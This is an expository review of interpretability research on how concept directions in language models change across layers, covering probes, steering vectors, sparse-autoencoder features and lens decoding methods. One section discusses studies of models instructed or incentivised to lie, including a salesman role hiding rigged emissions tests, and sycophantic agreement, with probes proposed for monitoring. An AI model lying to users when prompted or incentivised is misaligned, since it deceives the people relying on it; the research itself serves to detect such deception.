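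The truth of a statement can have the same structure as XOR. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, study a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and an attribute, such as France and Paris. In their simplified model, attention is uniform, so a linear probe's score before normalisation is the sum of one term for the subject and one for the attribute. The scores of the true pairs France–Paris and Germany–Berlin therefore add up to the same total as those of the false pairs France–Berlin and Germany–Paris, so no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this, and also prove that normalisation makes the pairs linearly separable.

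In the solution the model learns, the head adds the subject's correct attribute to the stream and subtracts the subject itself. For the attribute in the pair, it adds the matching subject and subtracts that attribute. These four terms cancel when the pair is true, but they all remain when it is false and make the activation longer. A linear probe can't read length, but normalisation divides the activation by it.

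In a simple example that ignores the averaging over tokens, each of the four pieces has length 1. The activation also contains two vectors of length 1 that don't depend on truth, one for the current token and one for its position. The activation's total length is $\sqrt{2}$ for true pairs and $\sqrt{6}$ for false ones. After normalisation, the position component is 0.71 for true pairs and 0.41 for false ones, so a probe along that component can separate them.

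This explains how a linear encoding can appear within one layer, but not how encodings develop over many layers. Probes and steering usually work best in the middle of a network, but the theorems on linear structure cover only the last layer. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an open problem.

### Angles and the choice of inner product

Cosine similarity uses the ordinary dot product, one of many possible inner products. Park and colleagues point out that a model's training objective doesn't determine which one to use. If we replace every word vector $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every context vector $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible $A$, every product $\lambda \cdot \gamma$ stays the same, and so do the predictions, but the angles between word vectors can change.

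Take four words with these readout vectors:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| king | (−2, 0) |
| queen | (0, 1) |
| King | (0, −1) |
| Queen | (2, 0) |

The male-to-female direction is (2, 1) and the lower-to-upper-case direction is (2, −1). The angle between them is 53 degrees (cosine 0.6). If we halve the first coordinate of every word vector and double it in every context vector, the predictions don't change, but the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

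Park and colleagues want concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and capitalisation, to be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property a causal inner product, and estimate one from the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary:

$$\langle \bar\gamma, \bar\gamma' \rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \bar\gamma'$$

In the example, the covariance matrix has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the inner product of the two directions is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 - 2 \cdot 1 = 0$. The inverse of this matrix also converts a reading direction into an intervention direction, $\bar\lambda = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$. For gender, this gives (1, 2). Adding it to the context vector raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 4 and doesn't change the score of "King" relative to "king". Adding the reading direction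 (2, 1) instead raises these relative scores by 5 and 3, so it also makes capital letters more likely.

The direction for reading gender and the direction for changing it are 37 degrees apart in this example, although no layer has rotated anything. An angle between a probe from one layer and a steering vector from another could therefore be mistaken for a rotation when it comes from comparing two different kinds of direction.

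In Llama 2 7B, Park and colleagues found a common direction for every concept they tested except one of the 27, the relation between a thing and its parts. Most directions for different concepts were close to perpendicular under the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the inverse covariance makes nearly everything perpendicular. Its experiments found the same pattern for joy and sadness, for categories of random words, and even for a random, untrained readout. The four-word example has the same weakness, because any four vectors that form a parallelogram give perpendicular directions, provided adjacent sides aren't parallel. The objection undermines perpendicularity as evidence that a model has learned these concepts, but it doesn't affect the evidence from successful interventions.

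Even one inner product for all contexts may be too simple. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the average predicted word vector, rather than the context vector, along the probe. For a small step, this means multiplying the probe by the inverse of the word vectors' covariance matrix, with each word weighted by its current probability. The best direction for changing a concept then depends on the context, even at a fixed layer. In Gemma 3 4B, adding a probe for third-person verbs directly to the context vector raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to". The new method mostly moved probability from base verbs such as "maintain" to third-person forms such as "maintains".

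These results are about the output. Inside the network, normalisation means that only rotations of the coordinates leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Rotations preserve angles, so a trained transformer's residual stream has definite angles. Yao and colleagues accept that these angles are facts about one trained model, but argue that wider conclusions require showing that the angles recur across training runs. By contrast, the model's behaviour doesn't determine the angles within a head's query or key space, at least without rotary position embedding, because changes to the queries can cancel against changes to the keys.

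### Rotation within a plane and rotation of a plane

When a feature has two or more dimensions, a rotation can change the feature's value instead of where the model stores it. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small represents days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century as points on circles, in calendar order, and that Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates can split it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude may not form an irreducible feature, because they may be two separate features, but neither coordinate of a weekday circle is much use alone.

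If Monday is day 0, the model can represent day $k$ as

$$x = V \begin{pmatrix} \cos(2\pi k/7) \\ \sin(2\pi k/7) \end{pmatrix}$$

where the two columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Rotating the point by 103 degrees within the plane adds two days, so Monday becomes Wednesday. A later layer can still read the day from the same plane. If a layer instead rotates the plane itself, $V$ becomes $RV$, the day stays the same, and later components must read it from a different subspace.

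An old probe for Monday would fail differently in each case. After the rotation within the plane, it would respond to Saturday, which has moved to Monday's place. After a rotation into a plane at right angles to the first, it would receive no signal for any day. We can't tell from the activations alone whether a rotation within the plane has changed the day or only relabelled the circle. That depends on whether later components treat the new point as Wednesday. Interventions by Engels and colleagues on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest that these models use the circles to add days or months.

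A fixed matrix can always add two days. Adding a number $b$ that varies with the text requires a rotation whose angle depends on $b$:

$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a \cos\omega b - \sin\omega a \sin\omega b$$

The right-hand side contains products of the two inputs, which no fixed linear map can produce from their separate circles. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniformly distributed around the cycle, a linear probe on the four original coordinates explains none of the variance in $\cos\omega(a+b)$. XOR is the smallest case of this problem, because it is addition on a cycle of length two.

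Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models trained only on modular addition learned this method, known as the clock algorithm. Studies of arithmetic in larger models found that the models copied the numbers to the position just before the answer and calculated the result in later feed-forward layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers on a spiral in two-digit addition. Position along the spiral's axis represents a number's size, and the angle around the axis represents its place in a cycle.

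Lee and colleagues count circles and spirals as counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis. These shapes contradict the version in which each feature is a single direction, but not the version that allows low-dimensional subspaces. Engels and colleagues regard the circles they found as linear in this wider sense.

### Harder cases for the hypothesis

Some failures are harder to accommodate by adding dimensions. Lee and colleagues describe a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B in which a linear map could predict the representation of a country's capital from that of the country, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives. Linear maps tended to exist for relations whose members often appeared together in the training data. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that it concerns features, and that a relation between two features need not be linear,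 but the hypothesis then covers less of the information encoded in a model.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a linear representation forms from the claim that the model uses it, and they require an intervention as evidence of use.

However, interventions don't always work. Braun (2025) tested steering vectors on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly, which is evidence against the one-direction version of the linear representation claim for the behaviours where steering fails.

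He also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. A low cosine between two estimates of a concept's direction may therefore result from using different prompts, even when both estimates come from the same layer.

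## Tracking a concept's direction across layers and instructions

To test whether a concept's direction changes inside a model, researchers can estimate its difference-in-means direction at every layer using the same texts, or at one layer under two different instructions. They then compare the estimates by cosine similarity.

In 2026, studies using this method found low cosines between a concept's directions at different layers, and one found nearly opposite directions under two instructions. The studies describe these changes as rotation, but additive writes could produce many of the same cosines.

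### Seventeen concepts in 29 models

The broadest of these studies is Henry's *Geometric Evolution Maps*, whose second version appeared in August 2026. It covers 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation, plurality, urgency and deception, in 29 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of sentences, one that expressed the concept and a similar one that didn't. He recorded the residual stream at the last token of each sentence.

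He first measured how well the two groups separate at each layer $l$:

$$S(l) = \frac{\|\bar h_+^{(l)} - \bar h_-^{(l)}\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+^{(l)} + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-^{(l)}\big)}}$$

The score divides the distance between the groups' average activations by the typical spread within a group. It often peaks at several depths. Henry split the layers at the low points between peaks, which gave each concept an average of 2.21 regions per model. He then compared the concept's direction at the first and last layers of each region.

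Across all 493 combinations of model and concept, the cosine averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases. GPT-2 small had the lowest average, at 0.103, and Qwen2.5-3B had the highest, at 0.489. Henry ignored the sign of each cosine, so a direction that completely reversed would count as unchanged.

To check that this wasn't just estimation error, Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated the direction separately from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models. In an eighth, Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was only 0.760, and he concludes that 250 pairs are too few for that model family. He ran this check at the layer where the groups separate best, but the comparison across a region also uses the region's first layer, where the estimate is probably noisier.

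Noise at the first layer would have to be severe to explain the result. If two independent estimates each have a cosine of $c$ with the true direction, their cosine with each other is about $c^2$. If the true direction never changed and the last layer's estimate were perfect, an average cosine of 0.285 would mean that the first layer's estimates had a cosine of only about 0.08 with one another. Henry also thinks noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

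He then tested whether the later separation depends on the direction he had found. Just after a region ended, he removed the stream's component along the direction $u$, replacing each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

This reduced the separation at the final layer by an average of 66.3%, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. The concept's direction had a larger effect than all ten random directions in each of the 472 combinations he compared. (He left out 21 in which removing the concept's direction didn't reduce the separation, mostly from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium.)

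Random directions are a weak baseline, however. At its own layer, a difference-in-means direction contains the entire difference between the group averages. A random direction contains, on average, $1/d$ of a vector's squared length, where $d$ is the model's width, or between 0.02% and 0.2% in these models. The experiment shows that much of the separation at the final layer depends on the direction Henry removed, but this would be true whether earlier layers had rotated the concept onto that direction or written it there. The experiment also did not measure any change in the model's output.

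### The layer where a direction settles

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, made stronger claims about the layer just after a region, where the direction seemed to have settled. Removing the concept there reportedly reduced its separation by 32.5 percentage points more than removing it at another layer of similar depth. Henry has withdrawn this claim. The test removed the concept after every region but at only one control layer, which he matched to the shallowest region.

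| Comparison | How often the "settled" layers did better |
|---|---|
| Against the layers where separation peaks | 341 of 493 (69.2%) |
| Against one control layer, matched to the shallowest region | 361 of 382 (94.5%) |
| Against one control layer per region, at matched depth | 263 of 493 (53.3%) |

The last row is statistically indistinguishable from chance, so the advantage over the peak layers seems to come mostly from depth. A later removal leaves the model fewer layers to rebuild the concept before Henry measures it.

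He has also withdrawn the claim that once a direction settles, it stays stable for the rest of the network. He had compared the settled direction only with the direction one layer later. In 45% of the regions, this meant comparing the final layer with itself, which always gives a cosine of 1. The average cosine in the other regions is 0.828. Version 2 also drops claims about differences between attention designs and about a threshold in model size.

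### What a low cosine leaves open

A cosine of 0.285 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, almost the same as the 72 degrees between (1, 0) and (1, 3) in the two-dimensional example, where a layer added a new component and left the old one intact. If the old component is unchanged, a cosine of $c$ means that the difference between the groups has grown to $1/c$ times its original length. For Henry's average, the difference would have grown by a factor of 3.5.

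We can't tell from the cosine whether this happened, because Henry scales every direction to length 1 before comparing them. His separation score includes the length but divides it by the spread within the groups, which can also change from layer to layer. The way he draws his regions makes a large increase more plausible. Every region after the first starts at a low point of the curve, where the group averages are close together relative to the spread, so a modest new write could outweigh the old difference.

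The average cosine also depends on where the regions begin and end. Cosines were lower in regions that spanned more layers (a correlation of −0.53), so dividing the same models differently would change the average. The largest change between neighbouring layers depends much less on the length of a region. The cosine at that step was 0.62 on average, so some single layers change the direction considerably.

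The groups may also differ in one feature at an early layer and in another at a later one. Sentences that express urgency may contain words such as "now" and "immediately", and early layers could separate the groups by those words while later layers separate them by the meaning of the whole sentence. We would label both directions "urgency", although neither feature had moved. Henry had human raters check a sample of the pairs, and they judged at least 76% of the contrasts valid for 14 of the 17 concepts, but even a valid pair can differ in more than one feature. For moral valence, causation and deception, many of the supposedly neutral sentences expressed the opposite of the concept.

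Henry's cosines show that the average difference between two groups of sentences points in different directions at different depths, but a probe from an earlier layer might still work at a later one, because the component it reads may still be there.

### Directions for risk-taking

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues reported an even faster drift. They asked whether steering a model towards risk changes both how it describes itself and how it plays two gambling games. They built steering vectors in nine ways, including from instructions to take risks, the model's own choices in the games, and descriptions of personality traits. They built each vector separately at every layer of four models, which had 28 to 34 layers.

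With most methods, a direction's cosine with its own version two layers away was about 0.5. Eight layers away, it had fallen close to the level of random directions, about 0.01 in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Addition alone is a less convincing explanation here. If the cosine halves every two layers, it reaches 0.06 after eight, and the difference between the groups would have to grow 16-fold for the old component to survive intact. It seems more likely that the layers cancel some of the old component or that the estimates are noisy, but we can't tell how much each contributes without the lengths of the differences.

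One method gave a different result, a direction that kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers. It averages activations over the model's own responses, written in a risk-seeking or cautious persona, while most of the others read a single token at the end of the prompt. The amount of drift therefore depends on how researchers estimate the direction, as well as on the concept and the model. Averaging over many tokens may remove position-specific content that changes quickly with depth.

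Most directions drifted, but the angles between them at any one layer were more stable. Vectors from similar methods resembled each other, and those that changed self-descriptions were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behaviour. The types of method compared explained 60% of the variation in the cosines between vectors, while depth explained 4.5% and the choice of model 0.6%. The paper describes this as a rotating frame with a stable relational structure. Computing the cosines at each layer and then averaging them gave results that differed by a factor of about eight from those from averaging each vector over layers first.

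This pattern only partly fits the stricter version of the frame rotation claim, in which one shared rotation preserves every angle between concepts. The cosines between different instruction-based vectors rose by roughly 0.36 over the middle half of the network, and those between vectors that changed self-descriptions rose at a similar rate. The near-perpendicular pairs stayed nearly perpendicular, but almost any two unrelated directions would do the same in a space this large.

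Additive writes could also explain why similar vectors drift together. Two methods that use similar prompts create similar differences in the residual stream. If a later layer responds to one difference by adding a new vector, it will probably add much the same vector in response to the other, so both directions change but stay similar.

Related evidence comes from a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues on 171 emotion concepts in that model, which found that their geometry was stable across depth, especially from the early-middle layers onwards. Geometry here means how the emotions are arranged relative to one another, which could stay the same even if the individual directions moved.

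### Matching learned features between layers

Difference-in-means directions depend on a researcher's choice of concept and sentences. Sparse autoencoders avoid this choice by learning a large dictionary of features from the activations, but the features learned at one layer aren't matched to those learned at another.

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learn a single dictionary for several layers at once. In the version that *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes, each layer $l$ has its own encoder and decoder, but all layers share one list of feature strengths $f$:

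$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_l W_\text{enc}^l\, a^l(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a^l(x) = W_\text{dec}^l\, f(x)$$

Here $a^l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$, $\hat a^l(x)$ is its reconstruction, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that leaves only a few features active. Column $k$ of $W_\text{dec}^l$ is the vector for feature $k$ at layer $l$. A feature can therefore persist through the network while its direction changes, and researchers can check for this by comparing column $k$ across layers. Separating features that persist unchanged from those that later layers modify is one of the main uses of crosscoders, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

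The columns also keep their lengths, which makes them more informative than normalised directions. If a feature's column changes from (1, 0) to (1, 3), the old component is still there. If it changes to (0.316, 0.949), most of that component has gone. Normalising would hide this difference, because both new columns point in the same direction. However, a crosscoder is built on the assumption that each feature has the same strength at every layer. If two features nearly always occur together, it may represent them as one feature whose direction changes.

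Another approach is to train an autoencoder at each layer and then match features between layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this for neighbouring layers using only the autoencoders' weights, with no text or activations. This can work only if many features keep similar weights from one layer to the next, so its success suggests that the directions often change little over a single layer. The matches are imperfect. Replacing a layer's activations with a reconstruction from the previous layer's features damaged the model's predictions more than using an ordinary autoencoder reconstruction at either layer. Matching also became harder when more than 100 features were active at once.

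An unmatched feature may not have moved, because two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In Pythia-160M, their features matched less closely when the dictionaries were larger or when more features were active, and more closely after longer training. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) classes a feature as stable if it has a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every other training run. A study of drift between layers therefore needs a baseline that compares autoencoders trained separately on the same layer. Without that baseline, variability between autoencoders could look like a change in the model.

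Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the feed-forward outputs at that layer and all later ones. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), this lets researchers distinguish new features from those carried forward from earlier layers.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how much of each feature's output goes to later layers in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. For features that don't correspond to a single neuron, the share was generally above 0.8. A group of late-layer features that do correspond to neurons had a share of about 0.5. A feature that wrote equally strongly at its own layer and at five later ones would already exceed 0.8, so the higher figure is less striking than it looks. Still, it is consistent with later layers continuing to add vectors in response to the same feature. These vectors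 would change the feature's overall direction unless they all pointed the same way, but the study measured only their size.

These results don't establish how many features keep one direction through a whole network. The matches between neighbouring layers suggest that many features change direction slowly, whereas the vectors for risk-taking changed substantially within two layers. The two findings are compatible because a risk-taking vector is a difference between group averages, which can combine many features. Its direction can change when the relative strengths of those features change, even if each feature keeps the same direction.

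### Lying and changing perspective

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared a model's factuality directions at the same layer under different instructions. They gave the model statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" and asked whether each was true or false. One system prompt asked for ordinary, honest behaviour and another told the model to lie. They calculated the direction under each prompt by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 8B, with further tests on OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B.

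In the earliest layers, the activations under the two prompts largely overlapped. True and false statements then formed separate clusters, and the two factuality directions were roughly parallel. From about layer 9 of 32, the directions began to diverge, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite by the later layers. The paper's interpretation is that the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to follow the instruction.

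They looked for the same pattern in three other tasks:

- In the sycophancy task, the system prompt told the model to agree with the user, who then stated a wrong opinion about the statement.
- In the spatial task, Alice and Bob sat facing each other with a plant on one side of the table. The model had to say whether the plant was on the left or the right, from Alice's point of view or from Bob's. The researchers compared the left–right directions for the two.
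- Hallucination served as a negative control, since the model gives a false answer without any instruction to change it. The researchers asked each question ten times and compared questions that the model got right at least eight times with those it got wrong at least eight times.

They measured the change as the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. A drop of 2 would mean that the directions went from identical to opposite. They then shuffled the truth labels 10,000 times to see how often random labels gave a drop at least as large.

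| Task | System prompts | Average drop in cosine | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The results for lying and perspective are clear, but those for sycophancy and hallucination don't fit the paper's main account well. The drop for sycophancy is not statistically significant, while the drop for hallucination, the negative control, is smaller but significant. The test may be too strict for sycophancy. A random split rarely puts equal numbers of true statements in both groups, so a strong true–false difference could remain in the shuffled data and reverse there too.

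Yang and colleagues put more weight on the geometry of the hallucination results. True and false statements separated less well in those results, and the activations in the later layers lay along curves that a single direction described poorly. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had no stable fact to transform.

### A reversal without rotation

Yang and colleagues don't directly test another possible explanation for the lying experiment, which is that late layers add a vector for the answer the model is about to give. The model answers "True" to true statements under the honest prompt and "False" under the lying prompt. If researchers sort the activations by the truth of the statement, the answer vector would therefore point in opposite directions under the two prompts, even if no direction has rotated.

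We can see this with the same two-dimensional example. Let the difference between true and false statements be (1, 0) at first under both prompts. A later layer then writes the answer along the second axis, with a difference of 3 between "True" and "False". Sorted by truth, the difference becomes (1, 3) under the honest prompt and (1, −3) under the lying prompt. The cosine between them is −0.8, although the first axis still represents truth in exactly the same way under both. If the answer component has strength $s$ relative to the truth component, the cosine is

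$$\cos = \frac{1 - s^2}{1 + s^2}$$

| Strength of the answer component, $s$ | Cosine between the honest and lying directions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.6 | −0.44 |
| 3 | −0.8 |

As layers gradually strengthen the answer component, the directions go from parallel to perpendicular to nearly opposite, as they did in the experiment. To produce the average drop of 1.447, the answer component would have to be about 1.6 times as strong as the truth component.

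The labels matter because the main analysis includes only trials in which the model followed its instructions, so every lie is the opposite of the truth. Sorting these trials by answer instead of truth would reverse the lying direction and change the sign of every cosine. The two directions would then start out nearly opposite and become nearly parallel. Under this labeling, the late layers represent the answer in much the same way whether or not the model is lying.

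A fixed rotation can't be the cause, because applying the same rotation to the activations under both prompts would leave the cosine between the two factuality directions unchanged. The layer must treat true statements differently depending on the instruction. The answer is "True" when either the statement is true or the model has been told to lie, but not both. This is the XOR function, which requires a nonlinear operation. A model could use such an operation to rotate the truth direction only when it lies, or to compute the answer and write it somewhere new.

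The same interpretation can explain the spatial results, because the correct answer switches between left and right when the question is about Bob instead of Alice. Another problem with the sycophancy task is that the user's opinion is always wrong, so it is "True" whenever the statement is false. Activations that only reflected the user's words would therefore show a reversal when sorted by truth, even before the model had reached an answer.

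If the reversal comes from the answer, it should disappear when the model is told to lie but answers truthfully. The average drop was smaller in those cases, at 1.030 compared with 1.448 for successful lies, but this is based on only six system prompts. The remaining drop could be noise, since the measure picks the largest fall among many pairs of layers. This result links the reversal to the answer, but it would also fit a rotation that happens only when the model lies successfully.

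This alternative explains hallucination less easily. A confident wrong answer is also the opposite of the truth, so the directions for known and hallucinated answers should be opposite in late layers. They need not start out parallel, though, because the model may not represent the truth when it hallucinates. A drop from around 0 to nearly −1 would be close to the 0.881 that Yang and colleagues measured. But they saw no consistent change from parallel to opposite across layers, and the curved activations suggest something more complicated than one answer vector.

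A better test would train a truth probe on the middle layers under the honest prompt and apply it to the late layers under the lying prompt. If the original truth component is still there, the probe should detect it, provided the answer vector lies along a different direction. If the model has rotated that component to point the opposite way, the probe should give reversed answers.

### Patching heads and following single statements

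To look for causes, Yang and colleagues recorded each attention head's activations under both prompts. They then ran the model with the honest prompt but replaced a head's activations with that head's average activations under the lying prompt, a method called activation patching. Most heads had little or no effect on the answer when patched alone. The few with a large effect were mostly in layers 13 to 15.

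The researchers then ranked the heads by their effect and patched as many as 30 of them together. Patching a handful recovered most of the change in behaviour. As they patched more heads, the answers shifted further towards lying and the factuality direction moved further from its honest position. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either.

The paper's introduction cites evidence of a causal link between the rotation and the behaviour, but its section on these experiments is more cautious. It says that the results "do not directly establish a causal effect of rotation on behavior" and instead suggest that the rotation and the behaviour have a common cause. The answer-based reading would predict the same joint change, because patching the heads changes the answer, and changing the answer reverses the direction when one sorts by truth.

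If the average used for patching includes equal numbers of true and false statements, the patch is the same vector for both, so it can't directly change the difference between them. Later components would have to combine it with information about the statement to change the answer. These heads would then be passing on the instruction to lie.

Yang and colleagues also followed individual statements through the layers by projecting each activation onto three directions, which separated true from false statements, honest from lying instructions, and successful from failed lies. The paths for honest answers, successful lies and failed lies started close together and separated at around layer 9, where the factuality directions also began to diverge. Failed lies stayed with successful lies on the instruction direction and with honest answers on the success direction. On the true–false direction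 they followed neither, although the simplest version of the answer-based reading predicts that they would follow the honest answers.

A linear classifier trained on these paths could tell the three cases apart with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 77% on system prompts it hadn't seen in training. The paths therefore contain information about both the instruction and the outcome that isn't tied to one wording, which could help with monitoring. But rotating old content and adding new content would both separate the paths, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show which one the model did.

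The factuality directions also diverged when the researchers gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one scenario, the model played a Volkswagen salesman, and a customer asked about a rigged emissions test. A classifier trained on these scenarios reached 82% accuracy. One trained on explicit instructions to lie reached 68% on the new scenarios, and transfer in the other direction reached 76%.

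### Changes over a conversation

The context can also change how a model represents a claim. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues identified directions for properties such as factuality and followed them as a conversation developed. A model could represent information as factual at the start and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. These changes affected topics relevant to the conversation, while the representation of generic information mostly stayed the same.

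That contrast makes it unlikely that the whole frame rotated, since a rotation would have moved generic facts too. A simpler possibility is that the direction stays fixed while particular claims move from one side of it to the other. In that case, the model may be representing what counts as true in this conversation, such as within a story or a role it has taken on.

Even if generic facts keep their places along a direction, adding that direction to the residual stream could have dramatically different effects on the model's behaviour at different points in a conversation. Researchers who want to steer with it throughout a conversation would need to test it at several points.

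## Decoding middle layers with the model's own output vocabulary

How much a concept's direction changes between layers doesn't determine how close it is to the directions the readout uses. To test whether middle layers share the output's coordinates, researchers take the residual stream partway through the model and convert it into scores for vocabulary tokens, skipping the remaining layers. If relevant words score highly, the layer already holds some content in a form the readout can use. The three main decoding methods differ in what they substitute for the skipped layers.

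### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, substitutes nothing. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding directly to the stream $h_l$ at layer $l$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)$$

The model's actual scores are $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l + \sum_{k \ge l} F_k)$, where $F_k$ is what layer $k$ writes, so the lens treats every later write as zero. In GPT-2, the decoded predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method works much less well on some other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked token is often just the input token at that position.

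Some of these failures come from a systematic bias in the lens's predictions, though middle layers may also keep their content in different coordinates. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M differ from those of the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits. One likely reason for the bias is that later layers add a vector with a large constant part, which the lens leaves out. This constant shifts every activation by the same amount, so it doesn't rotate any concept's direction.

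### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a correction for each layer, made up of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$, and left the model itself unchanged:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

They called each pair a translator. Training minimised the average KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's final prediction and the decoded one:

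$$\min_{A_l,\, b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p_\text{final} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l)\big)\Big]$$

The tuned lens matched the final predictions of models with up to 20 billion parameters more closely than the logit lens did, and was much less biased.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also tested for drift between layers by comparing the covariance matrices of the activations in Pythia 12B. Two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without them, the matrices became steadily less similar the further apart the layers were. A translator trained on one layer usually performed only slightly worse on neighbouring layers. The drop in performance was larger where the covariances differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between the drop and covariance similarity.

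This is good evidence that something changes gradually with depth, but the change needn't be rotation. New content can change the covariance, just as it can reorder principal components, even when every layer leaves its input intact. Training can also make $A_l$ stretch, shrink or discard directions.

Later work casts doubt on how much the matrices translate. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared the two lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's direction for each token had a cosine of about 0.9 with the readout's direction. Removing $b_l$, which is the same for every input, made the two lenses' predictions nearly identical, so the tuned lens's advantage there came from that constant.

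In the middle layers, the tuned lens tends to show the final answer rather than the intermediate step. One prompt required the model to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. Belrose and colleagues chose a training objective meant to keep translators from learning information the model doesn't contain. But a translator can still learn what later layers usually compute, so a successful tuned lens is weak evidence that the answer is already present in other coordinates.

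### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 to avoid this problem. They measure how a small change to the stream at layer $l$ would affect the stream at the end of the model, and average the effect over many texts:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, and $t'$ runs over that position and all later ones. The derivative is a Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of each input coordinate on each output coordinate. The default is 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, although ten sequences are enough to beat the other two lenses.

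To take a reading, they record the stream at one layer and position, multiply it by $J_l$, and apply the usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

They then sort the vocabulary by score. When Claude Opus 4.5 processed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 first ranked top about 71% of the way through the model, and 42 at about 79%. The answer, 49, ranked top only in the final layers.

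The Jacobian lens can differ from a trained translator. Suppose a middle layer stores a number $a$, which is 1 where France is relevant and 0 elsewhere. Later layers add $a$ to the score for "France", and a neuron adds $2\,\text{ReLU}(a - 0.5)$ to the score for "Paris". Both scores are 1 higher when $a = 1$, so a linear map fitted to them gives "France" and "Paris" equal weight. The derivative of the "France" score is 1 everywhere. The derivative of the "Paris" score is 2 when $a = 1$ and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.02 if France is relevant at 1% of positions. The Jacobian lens therefore gives "Paris" only 2% as much weight as "France".

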